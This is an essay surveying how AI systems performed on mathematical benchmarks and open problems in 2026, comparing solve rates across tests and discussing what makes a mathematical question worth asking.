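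The 3% figure may understate what AI can do with problems of this kind. Bloom roughly estimates that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of similar calibre by August. The benchmark leaves these out because it includes only unsolved problems. The models also had to produce a Lean proof within the budget, which can be much harder than finding the argument. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary prose, but a complete Lean version, with all the background it needed, ran to 1.2 million lines. The scores also date from 1 September, before OpenAI's October release. Even so, 3% is far from robust success, and Epoch AI concluded that breakthroughs by AI were "real but still fairly uncommon".

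Another of its benchmarks, FrontierMath: Open Problems, has about 50 unsolved problems whose solutions an ordinary program can check without Lean. One is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with whole-number coefficients whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, known as M₂₃. Mathematicians believe such a polynomial exists but have never found one. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls the collection "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions to mathematics.

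Epoch AI removes a problem from its benchmark once anybody solves it, so the benchmark works better as a list of milestones than as a percentage. Adamczewski also cites an estimate that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required form, so even a perfect solver might get only 60–90%. OEIS Open largely avoids this difficulty because a model can score by disproving the conjecture.

### Tests that models outgrow

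Questions with known answers are always solvable, but models can go from solving fewer than half of them to solving most within months. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 research-level questions collected from 49 mathematicians in April and May 2026. Each had a definite answer that was hard to guess, and the organisers accepted a question only if at most three of five leading models got it right. In May the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 44 in a single run. In September GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro each solved 91. Across all rounds, only one question has not been solved by any model.

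Some of this progress came from better tools, since the September models could search the web and run code while the May models could not. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions when it could run code and 68 when it couldn't, because without code it used up its allowance on repeated searches. Repeated attempts also helped. In May, weaker models with 20 attempts each had solved two of the four questions that no model solved in September's single run. Stump and colleagues conclude that exercises based on published research are no longer hard enough to test the best models.

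The people who write such tests make mistakes too. During the later rounds in Leipzig, contributors corrected four of their own answers, and three of the new answers matched those GPT-5.5 Pro had given. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in the original FrontierMath benchmark, which typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. It released a corrected set of 338 problems in June 2026. Scores from before the correction are hard to interpret because a right answer gets no credit if the answer key is wrong. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

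Models have more room to improve on proofs. *TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) asked models to prove 300 statements from papers at three leading conferences in theoretical computer science, with the original proofs removed. GPT-5.6 Pro scored 68%, and a research harness named Colosseum scored 71%. The team can make a task harder without finding a new theorem. If a proof of Theorem T uses Lemma C, the easy version includes Lemma C and the hard version leaves it out, so the model has to discover it. In the hardest version, the model has to prove the paper's main result without any of the intermediate steps.

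An AI verifier graded these proofs, and in tests it agreed with human experts a little over 90% of the time. If it misjudged 10% of both correct and incorrect proofs, a system that solved 76% of the problems would score about 71%, and a perfect system would score only 90%. The models' training data may also have included some of the original proofs, because the papers date from 2020 to 2026.

### Why the rates differ so much

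The best score on each of these tests is as follows:

| Test | Problems | What counts as solved | Limit or typical cost | Best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig | 100 questions with known answers | Correct final answer | One attempt | 91% |
| TCS-Bench | 300 theorems from published papers | AI verifier accepts the proof | Not stated in money | 71% |
| OpenConjecture | 200 random recent conjectures | Model offers a proof or counterexample | A few dollars over three passes | 62.5% |
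| OEIS Open, subset | 100 conjectures about integer sequences | Lean proof | $200 | 44% |
| OEIS Open, full set | 492 conjectures about integer sequences | Lean proof | $50 | 30% |
| OpenAI's October run | About 4,000 open problems | OpenAI reports a result | Three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | 9% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 problems that Bloom chose | Lean proof | $300 | 3% |

Spending clearly isn't the main reason that solve rates differ between tests. OpenConjecture has one of the highest rates and cost a few dollars per problem, while FrontierMath Erdős has the lowest and allowed $300. Spending more on a given set of problems raises the rate slowly. If the rate on OEIS Open kept rising by ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, going from 44% to 64% would cost about $20,000 per conjecture.

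Success rates on the open problems probably differ mostly because the problems vary in difficulty and in how hard people have already tried to solve them. Bloom deliberately chose problems that had resisted serious effort. Gemini selected problems for OEIS Open under instructions to exclude famous ones and favour those that looked suitable for automated proof. OpenConjecture is closer to a cross-section of the conjectures mathematicians now write down, many of which are only months old. Leech and colleagues also contrast OpenAI's 9% in October with 45% in one of its earlier announcements. A different choice of problems could easily produce a gap of that size.

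The standard for success matters nearly as much. OpenConjecture's rate drops from 62.5% to about 53% after a model reviews the answers, and would drop further if experts rejected answers that exploit loose wording. OpenAI's rate falls from 9% to 6% if only full solutions count. Requiring proofs in Lean can make the rate too low, because it excludes correct arguments that the model didn't manage to formalize.

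Solve rates on the same problems also vary widely between systems. AlphaProof Nexus had solved 44 of the 492 OEIS conjectures, or 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 solved more than three times as many of them with a much simpler harness, at a similar cost per solution. Solve rates go out of date quickly, so a low one from the spring or summer of 2026 is weak evidence about the best systems in December.

Contamination, the presence of a problem's answer in a model's training data or search results, mostly inflates scores on problems people have already solved. Open problems are safer but not immune. Jenne and colleagues found that later papers had settled some of their supposedly open conjectures, and GPT-5.6 Sol could find those papers on the web. As more solutions appear, researchers will have to drop problems solved before a model's training data ended.

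### How well people would do

None of these studies gave the same problems to human specialists under comparable conditions, so none measures whether AI is ahead of people. The choice of problems fixes the human score in advance. It is 0% on open problems, which no person has solved, and 100% on problems with known answers, such as First Proof's, because at least one person has solved each of them. A model that solves 30% therefore looks superhuman on open problems and worse than human on problems with known answers.

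Estimates of human effort help a little. Mathematicians who contributed to FrontierMath: Open Problems guessed how long the person best suited to each problem would have to work on it full time to have a 50% chance of solving it. In Epoch AI's launch announcement, *FrontierMath*, the shortest guess is one to four weeks and the longest is three to ten years. The contributors stressed that their guesses might be no better than noise.

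OpenConjecture gives a rough measure of how many conjectures the whole field settles in a few months. Later papers had already settled nine of the conjectures that the models proved, so other authors had settled at least 4.5% of the 200 conjectures within months. For roughly 53%, a model had produced an answer that passed its own review. The comparison is unfair to people because nobody asked them to work on these conjectures, their nine solutions had to be good enough to post as papers, and the study may have missed others. On the other hand, some of those authors may have used AI.

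To compare AI systems with mathematicians fairly, organisers would draw problems at random before anyone had tried them, then give each one to both an AI system and specialists in its area. The specialists would be paid and would have access to the same literature and software, with enough time for a serious attempt, but they could not use AI. Referees would grade every solution by the same standard without knowing its source, and the organisers would publish every failure. They would also have to compare the two sides separately at equal time and at equal cost, since $300 buys many hours of work from an AI system and perhaps a few from a mathematician.

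Such an experiment would take about eight years of work if one specialist spent two weeks on each of 200 problems, and it would measure only typical specialists. To measure the best specialists, the organisers would need the few people most likely to solve each problem. To compare AI with the whole field, they would have to leave the problems open for years while mathematicians worked on them without AI, and fewer mathematicians now work that way.

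## Which kinds of stated problem suit AI search

GPT-6 Astra solved two of Bloom's 68 Erdős problems on every attempt and 63 of them on none, so some problems must suit a model much better than others. Gowers tried to work out which ones in his August essay. He began by noting that AI systems had settled nearly all of their most famous problems by finding an example or a counterexample. They had found a non-sofic group, ways to colour the links between surprisingly many people without making a one-coloured triangle, and sets of points with more unit distances than Erdős expected. They had also refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. Gowers wrote that models could also prove difficult general theorems, but that the best of these were mostly not at the level of the best counterexamples.

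### Two theorems with the same logical form

Gowers uses two old theorems to test the guess that models are good at statements that begin with "there exists". One is Ivan Vinogradov's 1937 theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes (for example, 29 = 3 + 7 + 19).

Efim Gluskin's 1981 theorem is about norms, which are ways of measuring length in n-dimensional space. A norm's unit ball is the set of points of length at most 1. In the plane, the usual norm gives a disc, and the norm that takes the larger of the two coordinates (ignoring signs) gives a square. The distance between two norms is the smallest factor C for which one unit ball, after a suitable linear stretch, fits inside the other and covers it when enlarged C times. The largest disc inside a square has to grow by a factor of √2 to reach the corners, so their distance is √2. Mathematicians already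 knew that the distance never exceeds n. Gluskin used random points to build pairs of unit balls whose distance is at least a fixed fraction of n.

With ∃ for "there exists", ∀ for "for every" and d for the distance, the two theorems are:

- Vinogradov: ∃N ∀ odd n ≥ N ∃ primes p₁, p₂, p₃ with p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = n
- Gluskin: ∃c > 0 ∀n ∃ n-dimensional norms X, Y with d(X, Y) ≥ cn

Vinogradov's and Gluskin's results have the same logical form, but mathematicians would call the first a general theorem and the second an example. Gowers says this is because n matters more in Vinogradov's theorem, where the whole difficulty is making three primes add up to a given n. Finding two norms in n dimensions is easy, and Gluskin's difficulty was getting them far apart. So the label depends on what people find hard about a problem, which can't be read off its logical form.

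It also depends on what mathematicians expected. Few experts, if any, strongly believed that all groups were sofic, so Gowers would call OpenAI's group the first example of a non-sofic group rather than a counterexample. On the colouring problem, he had been trying to prove what Astra eventually proved.

Mathematicians spend much of their time looking for things even when they want to prove a general theorem. A proof by induction, for example, may require finding a stronger statement that is easier to carry from one case to the next. Gowers feels he understands why Goldbach's conjecture is true, because a simple probabilistic model of the primes predicts it. But this would be of limited help in proving it, which would mainly require finding techniques powerful enough to make the prediction rigorous. A special talent for "there exists" problems would therefore help with almost all of mathematics,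 so it couldn't explain why models do better on some problems than on others.

### Wide knowledge and many cheap attempts

Gowers's explanation is that models can draw on a great deal of mathematics and work fast enough to get through many failed attempts. If so, they should do best on problems where the right method is to try many ideas, not necessarily novel ones, until one works.

The search for a proof is like a tree, with the problem at the root and each branch something one could try next, such as a lemma, a substitution or a known theorem. Suppose a proof takes twelve steps, with ten options at each, and only one of the 10¹² paths works. A searcher who can discard all but two options at each step, without ever discarding the right one, has only 2¹², or 4,096, paths left to try.

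| Steps in the proof | Paths with ten options per step | Paths with two options per step | Speed needed to make up the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 8 | 125 times |
| 12 | 10¹² | 4,096 | 244 million times |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | About a million | 95 trillion times |

A fast computer can easily make up for poor judgment on a short proof, but not on a long one. Real searches are more complicated than this, because several paths may lead to a proof and a good searcher sometimes discards the right option. If the searcher has a 5% chance of making that mistake at each of twelve steps, it keeps the right path only 54% of the time.

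Wide knowledge can shorten the search tree. If a known theorem replaces six of the twelve steps, someone who knows it needs seven steps, counting the theorem itself, and faces 10⁷ paths instead of 10¹². But wide knowledge also adds branches, because each known technique is another option to try.

Gowers lists eight ways to look for an example and expects models to be well suited to four of them. They can try standard examples one after another, build an object piece by piece to meet a list of easy conditions, choose one at random, or show that nearly every object of some kind will do. Three other methods require the searcher to judge whether the work is going well. One can leave the object undefined and let the attempted proof dictate its properties, try to prove the opposite and see where that fails, or make a guess and repair its faults. (He doesn't say which group the eighth method, combining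 basic examples by standard constructions, belongs to.)

The random conjectures in OpenConjecture fit this picture quite well, since many of the accepted counterexamples were off-the-shelf.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) gives a detailed record of one AI search. An Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to the model. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of the zeros the hypothesis concerns have real part 1/2, up from about 42%. According to an appendix to *More than two thirds of the zeta zeros are simple* (2026), the first session generated over 600 approaches. After hostile review by the model, 106 survived as consistent fragments, but none was even a partial proof of the hypothesis. Over two sessions the model started about 60 further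 agents. Two made the key mathematical steps, 13 contributed supporting ideas, 30 pursued unproductive approaches, 13 acted as reviewers and two drafted the paper.

This looks very much like trial and error. The review usefully removed wrong ideas, but an idea can be free of contradictions and still not help solve the problem.

### A nose for promising directions

The review lacked what Gowers calls a "nose", the ability to sense when one is making progress and so to prune the search tree. He thought models didn't quite have it in August. GPT-5.6 Pro often gave him approaches that looked promising until he thought about them carefully. It would also report that it had reduced his problem to a narrower one, which sounded encouraging until it had happened five times without obvious progress.

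Finished papers are a poor way to learn this skill because they present a tidied version of the path that worked and leave out the directions the author abandoned and why. Gowers says that human students don't learn much about research from papers either, but learn by doing it.

Models now also learn partly from their own attempts, including failed ones, through reinforcement learning. But when the reward depends only on the final proof, training also reinforces the ideas that failed on the way to a success. Gowers adds that a model with broad knowledge and plenty of computing power gains little from pruning unpromising ideas.

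He suggests changing the reward so that a model loses credit for exploring too many dead ends or for taking the answer from the literature. Suppose two attempts reach a proof, one after two dead ends and the other after 40. With the usual reward both score 1, so training favours neither. If each dead end lowers the score by 0.01, they score 0.98 and 0.60. The average is 0.79, so the first attempt gets a weight of +0.19 and the second −0.19, and training favours the more direct search. However, somebody has to define a dead end, and a heavy penalty might also discourage the model from trying unlikely ideas that sometimes work.

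### What the later results change

Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in the October release, or 21%. This doesn't refute Gowers, because he was writing about the most notable results, not the average one. Judging whether models are especially good at counterexamples would also require knowing how many of the roughly 4,000 problems had one to find. If 10% of them did, then 21% of the solutions would be a disproportionate share.

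The most notable results are stronger evidence against the pattern he described. They now include three general theorems at least as famous as the August examples: OpenAI's October bound of 7/8 on the real parts of zeta's zeros (the quasi-Riemann hypothesis), the Riemann hypothesis itself and VP ≠ VNP. So AI's best theorems no longer lag behind its best counterexamples.

But Gowers never thought the pattern went very deep, and his explanation in terms of knowledge and attempts has held up better. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, whose techniques the quasi-Riemann proof uses, calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Mathematicians had expected any such proof to need new concepts. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote in an October digest that "no one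 ever imagined" a proof of this result that didn't also prove the full Riemann hypothesis.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says that OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems in the October papers use one of his favourite tricks, though the problems "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a manifold, a space that looks flat close up, with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. Nuccio's remark about the breadth of the Riemann proof is similar.

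A proof can contain a new idea even if its ingredients are old. *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, May 2026) describes a small case that readers can follow in detail. It concerns how many different totals can be made by adding h numbers from a set of k whole numbers, with repeats allowed. When h is 2, {0, 1, 2} gives five totals and {0, 1, 3} gives six. The question is how large the numbers have to be for such sets to achieve every possible count of totals.

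Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had built such sets from powers like 1, 4, 16, 64, …, which grow exponentially with k. The powers are useful because nearly all their sums differ, and the coincidences come from one number being four times another. ChatGPT replaced the chain of powers with separate pairs u and 4u, taking the values of u from a set whose sums up to a certain length have no coincidences. The pairs keep about half of the "four times" relations, and the numbers grow only polynomially.

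Mathematicians have known how to construct suitable values of u since 1938, but Rajagopal called the idea of using them here "completely original" as far as he could tell. He would have been very proud to find it after a week or two. The model found it in less than an hour, although most of the surrounding argument follows his own proof.

Gowers remarks in the May post that a lot of good human mathematics combines existing ideas. This makes his hypothesis hard to refute, because a critic can describe almost any proof as a combination of known ideas. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a catalogue of the devices in the October papers, has a grade called "new combination". AI systems assessed the novelty of these devices, and the later mathematical review did not repeat every literature search. Aaronson is more generous and writes of "the clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers", but he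 wrote this three days after the release, too soon for anyone to have read them all.

The number of tokens used for the October results is better evidence, and it counts against one part of Gowers's picture. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the average result took 1 to 20 million tokens. If trying a path takes 1,000 tokens, 20 million tokens are enough for 20,000 paths. With ten options at each step, that covers a tree a little over four steps deep. To search twelve steps deep, the model would have to narrow its options to about 2.3 per step. Speed alone therefore can't explain the results. Either many of these problems had short solutions for someone with the right knowledge, or the model was already pruning well.

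Two searches on the Riemann hypothesis allow a rough comparison of AI search with and without an expert's guidance. Claude's 600 approaches in the summer produced no partial proof, while the search that Alpöge guided in the autumn succeeded. A newer model or more computing power may explain much of the difference. But if Alpöge's account is right, a person made a crucial choice of direction, and Gowers thought people might keep an advantage in making such choices.

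### The cap-set standard

Gowers uses the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem as his standard for a method that is surprising, hard to find by accident and natural in hindsight.

The problem is about points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, in every coordinate, their entries are all the same or all different. How many of the 3ⁿ points can one choose without including a line? In the card game Set, which has n = 4 and 81 cards, the answer is 20. Before 2016 the best upper bound for large n was 3ⁿ divided by slightly more than n. Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt then lowered it to about 2.756ⁿ by adapting an argument that Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach had just found for a related problem. For n = 1,000 and ignoring constants, the old bound improves on 3ⁿ by a factor of a little over 1,000, and the new one by a factor of more than 10³⁶.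 Gowers recalls that the method was completely unlike anything he had thought of trying, and that a flurry of activity followed as people found out what it could do.

No AI result of 2026 clearly meets this standard yet. Rajagopal's example is original, and he has good intuition for it in hindsight, but it is a modest extension of his own work. The specialists describe the unique games proof as surprising but unnatural, and they say the Aaronson-Ambainis proof comes closer to the standard but combines earlier work.

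The quasi-Riemann proof did lead to some further work. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) keeps the proof's main formulas, varies its parameters and lowers the 7/8 in three stages, which is the kind of follow-up Gowers had in mind. Other follow-ups contain little about the method. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) improves the bound on a number that is zero exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it assumes the 7/8 result without examining the proof. Within weeks, Alpöge's proof superseded both papers' conclusions about the zeta function, so mathematicians may now have less reason to develop the October method.

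Alpöge's own proof is the obvious candidate. In the announcement, which *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) quotes at length, he calls one of the proof's two starting ideas "new and shocking". He isn't a neutral judge, and other experts can't yet make sense of his outline. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, doesn't judge the method. He first compared Alpöge to someone who takes a book with a proof in it off a library shelf, then agreed with a critic that this suggested too little agency, and admitted that he didn't know how to judge the achievement. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

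The cap-set proof was a few pages long, so other mathematicians could absorb it and start using it almost at once. They can't do that with 17 million lines of Lean. Terence Tao distinguishes a result's first proof from its right proof, which often comes later, and the Riemann method may not look natural until somebody finds the right proof. The VP ≠ VNP proofs are less than two weeks old, so it is too early to say that AI has failed Gowers's test.

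It may be possible to automate part of the test. *Proof Perplexity* (2026) proposes asking, for each step of a proof, whether a search with a fixed budget can recover it from known results and the earlier steps. The paper tries this on the Lean version of Claude's August theorem about the zeta zeros. The method measures how hard a step is to find by search, at least for one search program and one budget. It can't measure whether the step will seem natural afterwards.

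### Pruning a search and choosing a question

A mathematician who keeps two of ten possible lemmas has to judge which are promising before anyone knows which are true or would help. Choosing a research problem takes much the same judgment, and a proof checker can't help with either choice at that stage. GPT-5.6 Pro kept offering Gowers narrower problems, which were new questions, but it seemed unable to tell which of them were worth asking.

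A lemma is promising if it helps prove a theorem that someone has already stated, and a finished proof eventually settles whether it did. Someone choosing what to study has no stated theorem to judge the choice by. Gowers observed in May that mathematicians in combinatorics often work backwards from a given question, while those in other areas start with a circle of ideas and see where it leads. The second way of working requires telling interesting observations from uninteresting ones, and it wasn't obvious to him how well models would do that.

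*AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) found that, in published accounts of 11 problems, the AI accounts concentrate on settling problems and recombining ideas, while the human papers give much more space to methods, limitations and questions for later research. This compares how people and AI systems write, not how they think, and someone announcing a solution has less reason to discuss what to ask next.

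A developer can reward a model for picking a lemma that led to a verified proof, but has no comparable way to check whether an observation might open up a new field. A model could therefore become excellent at judging which steps are likely to produce a proof and still be poor at choosing questions.

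## What makes a mathematical question good

Producing questions is easy if it doesn't matter which ones they are. Litt points out that a computer or a monkey could "simply conjecture all mathematical propositions in alphabetical order". If the propositions were sorted by length first, every good conjecture would eventually appear on the list, so the value must lie in selecting a few statements from it. A machine can also generate theorems endlessly by applying the rules of deduction to the axioms. According to Gangloff's *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), computer scientists were already using this procedure as a baseline in 1957, under the name "British Museum algorithm", and it yields almost nothing that anyone would call mathematics.

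The list would be very long. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes a little over 90 characters. With an alphabet of 100 characters there are 10¹⁸⁰ strings of length 90, nearly all of them nonsense. A program could discard the strings that aren't well formed, and an AI system could remove many of the statements whose answers are known. Most of what was left would be questions like this one:

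Is the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π odd?

The question is precise, and it is open because nobody has a method fast enough to find that digit. But no mathematician would work on it, because nothing else depends on the answer, and someone who learned it would know no more about the next digit. Whether half of π's digits are odd in the long run is a much more interesting question, because a proof would require finding some reason why the digits behave as they do.

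### Four ways of asking questions

Mathematicians do at least four things that one could call asking questions. They differ in how much already exists when the work begins:

| Activity | What exists beforehand | What the mathematician adds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among known problems | The statements | A judgment about which to work on | Bloom's selection of 68 Erdős problems |
| Conjecturing | The definitions | A new statement | Goldbach's conjecture |
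| Inventing a framework | A sense that something should be true | Definitions that make it possible to say what | The concept of a group |
| Setting a programme | The mathematics done so far | A direction, with most of the problems still to be formulated | Robert Langlands's 1967 plan to connect number theory with the study of symmetry |

Abouzaid and colleagues divide research into questions, frameworks and proofs, and put creating questions and selecting them under one heading. An AI system could easily be good at one and poor at the other. It can choose among known problems by judging statements that people have already written down, but to set a research programme it has to find a direction before there are any statements to judge.

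Frameworks get the least attention outside mathematics. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes one from his research in Garside theory, a branch of algebra. He calls Theorem 0.5 of an old preprint his second-best result, although its proof takes only a few pages and the statement was easy to write down once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that "something like Theorem 0.5" should exist and finding slightly more general axioms in which to express it. Bessis later used one of the new definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, and that solution made his reputation.

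This is one mathematician's account of his own work, and he never wrote out the hundreds of pages of background that the preprint needed, though a later 700-page book supplied much of it. But if he is right about which part was difficult, a benchmark that asked for a proof of Theorem 0.5 would have tested only the easy part.

### What Weil asked in 1949

The Weil conjectures show how a good conjecture can lead to a new framework. In 1949 the mathematician André Weil asked how many solutions an equation has in a finite number system. The simplest such systems consist of the numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime, and replace each sum or product with its remainder after division by p. When p is 5, for example, 3 + 4 = 2.

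The equation y² = x³ + x + 1 has eight solutions when p = 5. If x is 0, then y² = 1, which has the two solutions y = 1 and y = 4 (because 16 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5). The values 2, 3 and 4 for x also give two solutions each, while x = 1 gives y² = 3, which has none. Geometers add one "point at infinity", which makes nine.

The system of five numbers is part of larger ones with 25 numbers, 125 numbers and so on, and there the equation has 27 and 108 solutions. If Nₘ is the count in the system with 5ᵐ numbers, then

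Nₘ = 5ᵐ + 1 − αᵐ − βᵐ,

where α and β are the complex numbers (−3 + i√11)/2 and (−3 − i√11)/2. Both have absolute value exactly √5. One can work out α and β from the first count alone, so the number 9 determines all the others.

The formula is also related to the shape that the solutions form when x and y are complex numbers, which is the surface of a doughnut. Topologists describe this surface by the numbers 1, 2 and 1, because it has one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. The formula's terms follow the same pattern, with one of size 1, two of size (√5)ᵐ and one of size 5ᵐ.

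Weil had already proved that this works for every equation that describes a smooth curve. In 1949 he checked a family of equations with more unknowns and conjectured that all smooth systems of equations behave the same way. According to the conjecture, the counts can be computed from finitely many complex numbers whose absolute values are powers of √p. The number of these with each absolute value equals the number of holes of the matching dimension in the shape. The claim about absolute values is the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis.

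Weil's conjectures were precise, but mathematicians lacked the concepts to prove them. In the 1920s, Solomon Lefschetz had found a formula that counts the points a map leaves in place, using the map's effect on the holes in a space. Raising every coordinate to the power 5ᵐ leaves in place exactly the solutions in the system with 5ᵐ numbers, so the formula seemed suited to counting them. But the usual definition of a hole relies on continuous paths and surfaces, which don't exist in a finite number system.

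In the early 1960s Alexander Grothendieck, working with Michael Artin and others, developed étale cohomology, a theory of holes that doesn't need continuous paths. It depended on Grothendieck's new foundations for algebraic geometry, which run to thousands of pages. By the middle of the decade they had proved every claim except the one about sizes. Pierre Deligne proved that one in 1973 by adapting an idea from a 1939 paper on modular forms, instead of using the approach Grothendieck had planned.

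The consequences went far beyond counting solutions. Deligne's theorem settled a 1916 conjecture of Srinivasa Ramanujan about the coefficients of a certain infinite product. In 1983 Gerd Faltings used the Weil conjectures to prove that a large class of equations have only finitely many solutions in fractions. Étale cohomology became a standard tool, and Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depends on it.

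Mathematicians didn't need any of this to prove part of the conjectures. In 1960 Bernard Dwork used a different method to show that finitely many complex numbers determine all the counts. His proof didn't explain why those numbers should match the holes in a shape, but étale cohomology did. Dwork's method later grew into a theory of its own, but his 1960 proof was already enough for someone who only wanted to know whether his part of the conjectures was true.

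Weil had good reasons to think his question was worth asking. He had a proof for curves, a family of cases he had checked, and a striking match with topology that nobody could explain. But he couldn't have listed its consequences, because they involved concepts nobody had invented yet.

### Hilbert, Thurston and Tao

Hilbert (1900) set out problems for the new century in his Paris lecture *Mathematical Problems*. He called it "difficult and often impossible" to judge a problem's value in advance, because the value depends on what science gains from it, but he suggested some criteria. A good problem should be clear and easy to understand, and difficult enough to be enticing without being completely inaccessible. It should also be a guide post to hidden truths.

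One of Hilbert's examples is Fermat's Last Theorem, which he called "very special and apparently unimportant". He wrote that it led Ernst Kummer to invent ideal numbers, which restore unique factorization in number systems where a number can split into primes in more than one way. A more general form of ideal numbers became central to number theory. But the historian Harold Edwards later argued that Kummer was mainly interested in a question about reciprocity laws. If Edwards is right, Hilbert credited the wrong question half a century after Kummer's work, so a problem's value can be hard to judge even with hindsight.

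Hilbert judged a problem by what science gains from it. Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) asked instead how mathematicians advance human understanding. He objected to the common picture of mathematics as definitions, theorems and proofs because it doesn't explain where the questions come from. The 1976 computer-assisted proof that four colours are enough for any map caused a long controversy. Thurston thought few people doubted the theorem, and that they were unhappy because they still didn't understand why it was true. He compared them to people who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find they didn't really want the list.

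A result can be valuable by one standard and not by the other. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis solves a problem on Hilbert's own list, but by Thurston's standard it is worth little until someone understands it.

Thurston was also defending his own work, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used his geometrization programme as an example, because he never published a full proof of his main result. In their reply, *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they complained that he had steered the discussion away from "truth in advertising". Their complaint matters for questions too, because part of what draws people to a problem is that everyone agrees it is still open. Bessis announced his best theorem in a remark at the bottom of a slide and never wrote a proof, and he now thinks he removed any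 incentive for someone else to write one.

In *What is good mathematics?* (2007), Tao lists 21 kinds of good mathematics and sees no obvious way to rank them. Two of them are mainly about questions. "Vision" is a fruitful long-range programme or set of conjectures, and "taste" is the choice of a research goal that is interesting in itself and affects important topics. Tao warns that a field can decline if it pursues only one or two of the 21 kinds. It might fill up with astounding conjectures that nobody has any hope of proving, or with one-off solutions to unrelated problems. What counts as good therefore depends on the state of the field. A field with few problems may need bold conjectures, and one with many unconnected results may need a theory to organise them.

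Tao's main example begins with a theorem that Bartel van der Waerden proved in 1927. If every whole number is given one of finitely many colours, some colour contains evenly spaced sequences of every length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23. The proof gave enormous bounds on how far one must look to find them. Tao credits Erdős and Pál Turán with good taste for trying to improve these bounds, which led them to conjecture that any set containing a positive share of the whole numbers has such sequences. Endre Szemerédi later proved the conjecture, and a lemma he used about very large networks has many other applications. Hillel Furstenberg then found a very different proof using ergodic theory, which led to further theorems.

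Tao suggests that good mathematics of one kind tends to produce good mathematics of other kinds, so a single notion of quality may underlie all of them. Szemerédi's theorem illustrates this well, but it is a success chosen in hindsight. A fair test would also include questions that looked just as promising in the 1930s and led nowhere.

### Counterexamples to the usual criteria

People usually cite difficulty, simplicity, links between fields and fruitfulness as marks of a good mathematical question, but a bad question can easily have any one of them.

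The question about π is extremely difficult, and *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) describes an even more extreme case. It is the claim that a certain formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. Some enormous values of k have short descriptions, so the claim can be short, but any proof of it within the system needs at least about √k symbols. There is a claim like this for every k, and few people would care about any one of them. Georg Cantor's question of whether the whole numbers can be paired off with the real numbers helped to start set theory, even though the standard proof that they can't takes only a paragraph.

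Simplicity doesn't make a question good either, since the question about π fits on one line. The Hodge conjecture requires thousands of lines of definitions, yet it is one of the Clay Institute's prize problems.

Artificial links between fields are easy to make. For example, we could ask whether the Nth digit of π is odd, where N is the number of different knots with 100 crossings. This connects knot theory with π, but we would learn nothing about either from the answer. Weil's link between counting and topology was valuable because it held in every case he could check and nobody knew why.

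Fruitfulness is the hardest criterion to dismiss, because it is close to what Hilbert meant by a problem's value. But a bad question can be fruitful by accident. In 1867 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were knotted vortices in an invisible fluid that filled space. His colleague Peter Guthrie Tait began to list the possible knots, hoping they would correspond to the chemical elements. The fluid doesn't exist, but Tait's tables helped to start knot theory. Someone choosing a question also can't yet see what it will lead to, and has to guess from the other criteria.

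Novelty also fails as a criterion for a good question. Gangloff contrasts a dull generalization, which is new but has a routine proof, with a reformulation that adds no new fact but makes many other proofs shorter.

In *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, Chen and Jiang (2026) gave an AI system three criteria to follow: foresight, bridges between fields and extreme simplicity. They thought many of the resulting problems had research value, but found them "not so exciting". Their instructions illustrated each criterion with a famous example, such as the Riemann hypothesis for foresight. Such an example can show what foresight looks like afterwards, but not how to recognise it in a new problem.

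### Value as compression

A single quantity, compression, could replace the list of criteria. Bengio and Whitammer (2024) suggest in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* that a theorem is useful if it helps to compress the set of all provable statements. (Some catalogues list the essay under Bengio and Malkin.) A good collection of theorems would be short, yet people could derive many other statements from it in a few steps.

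The essay gives this idea in words, but one can write it as a formula. Let T be the set of known theorems and t a new one. Choose a finite collection of provable statements, and let Rₖ(T) be the number of them that one can derive from T in at most k steps. The gain from adding t is then

Gₖ(t) = Rₖ(T ∪ {t}) − Rₖ(T),

which one has to weigh against the length of t.

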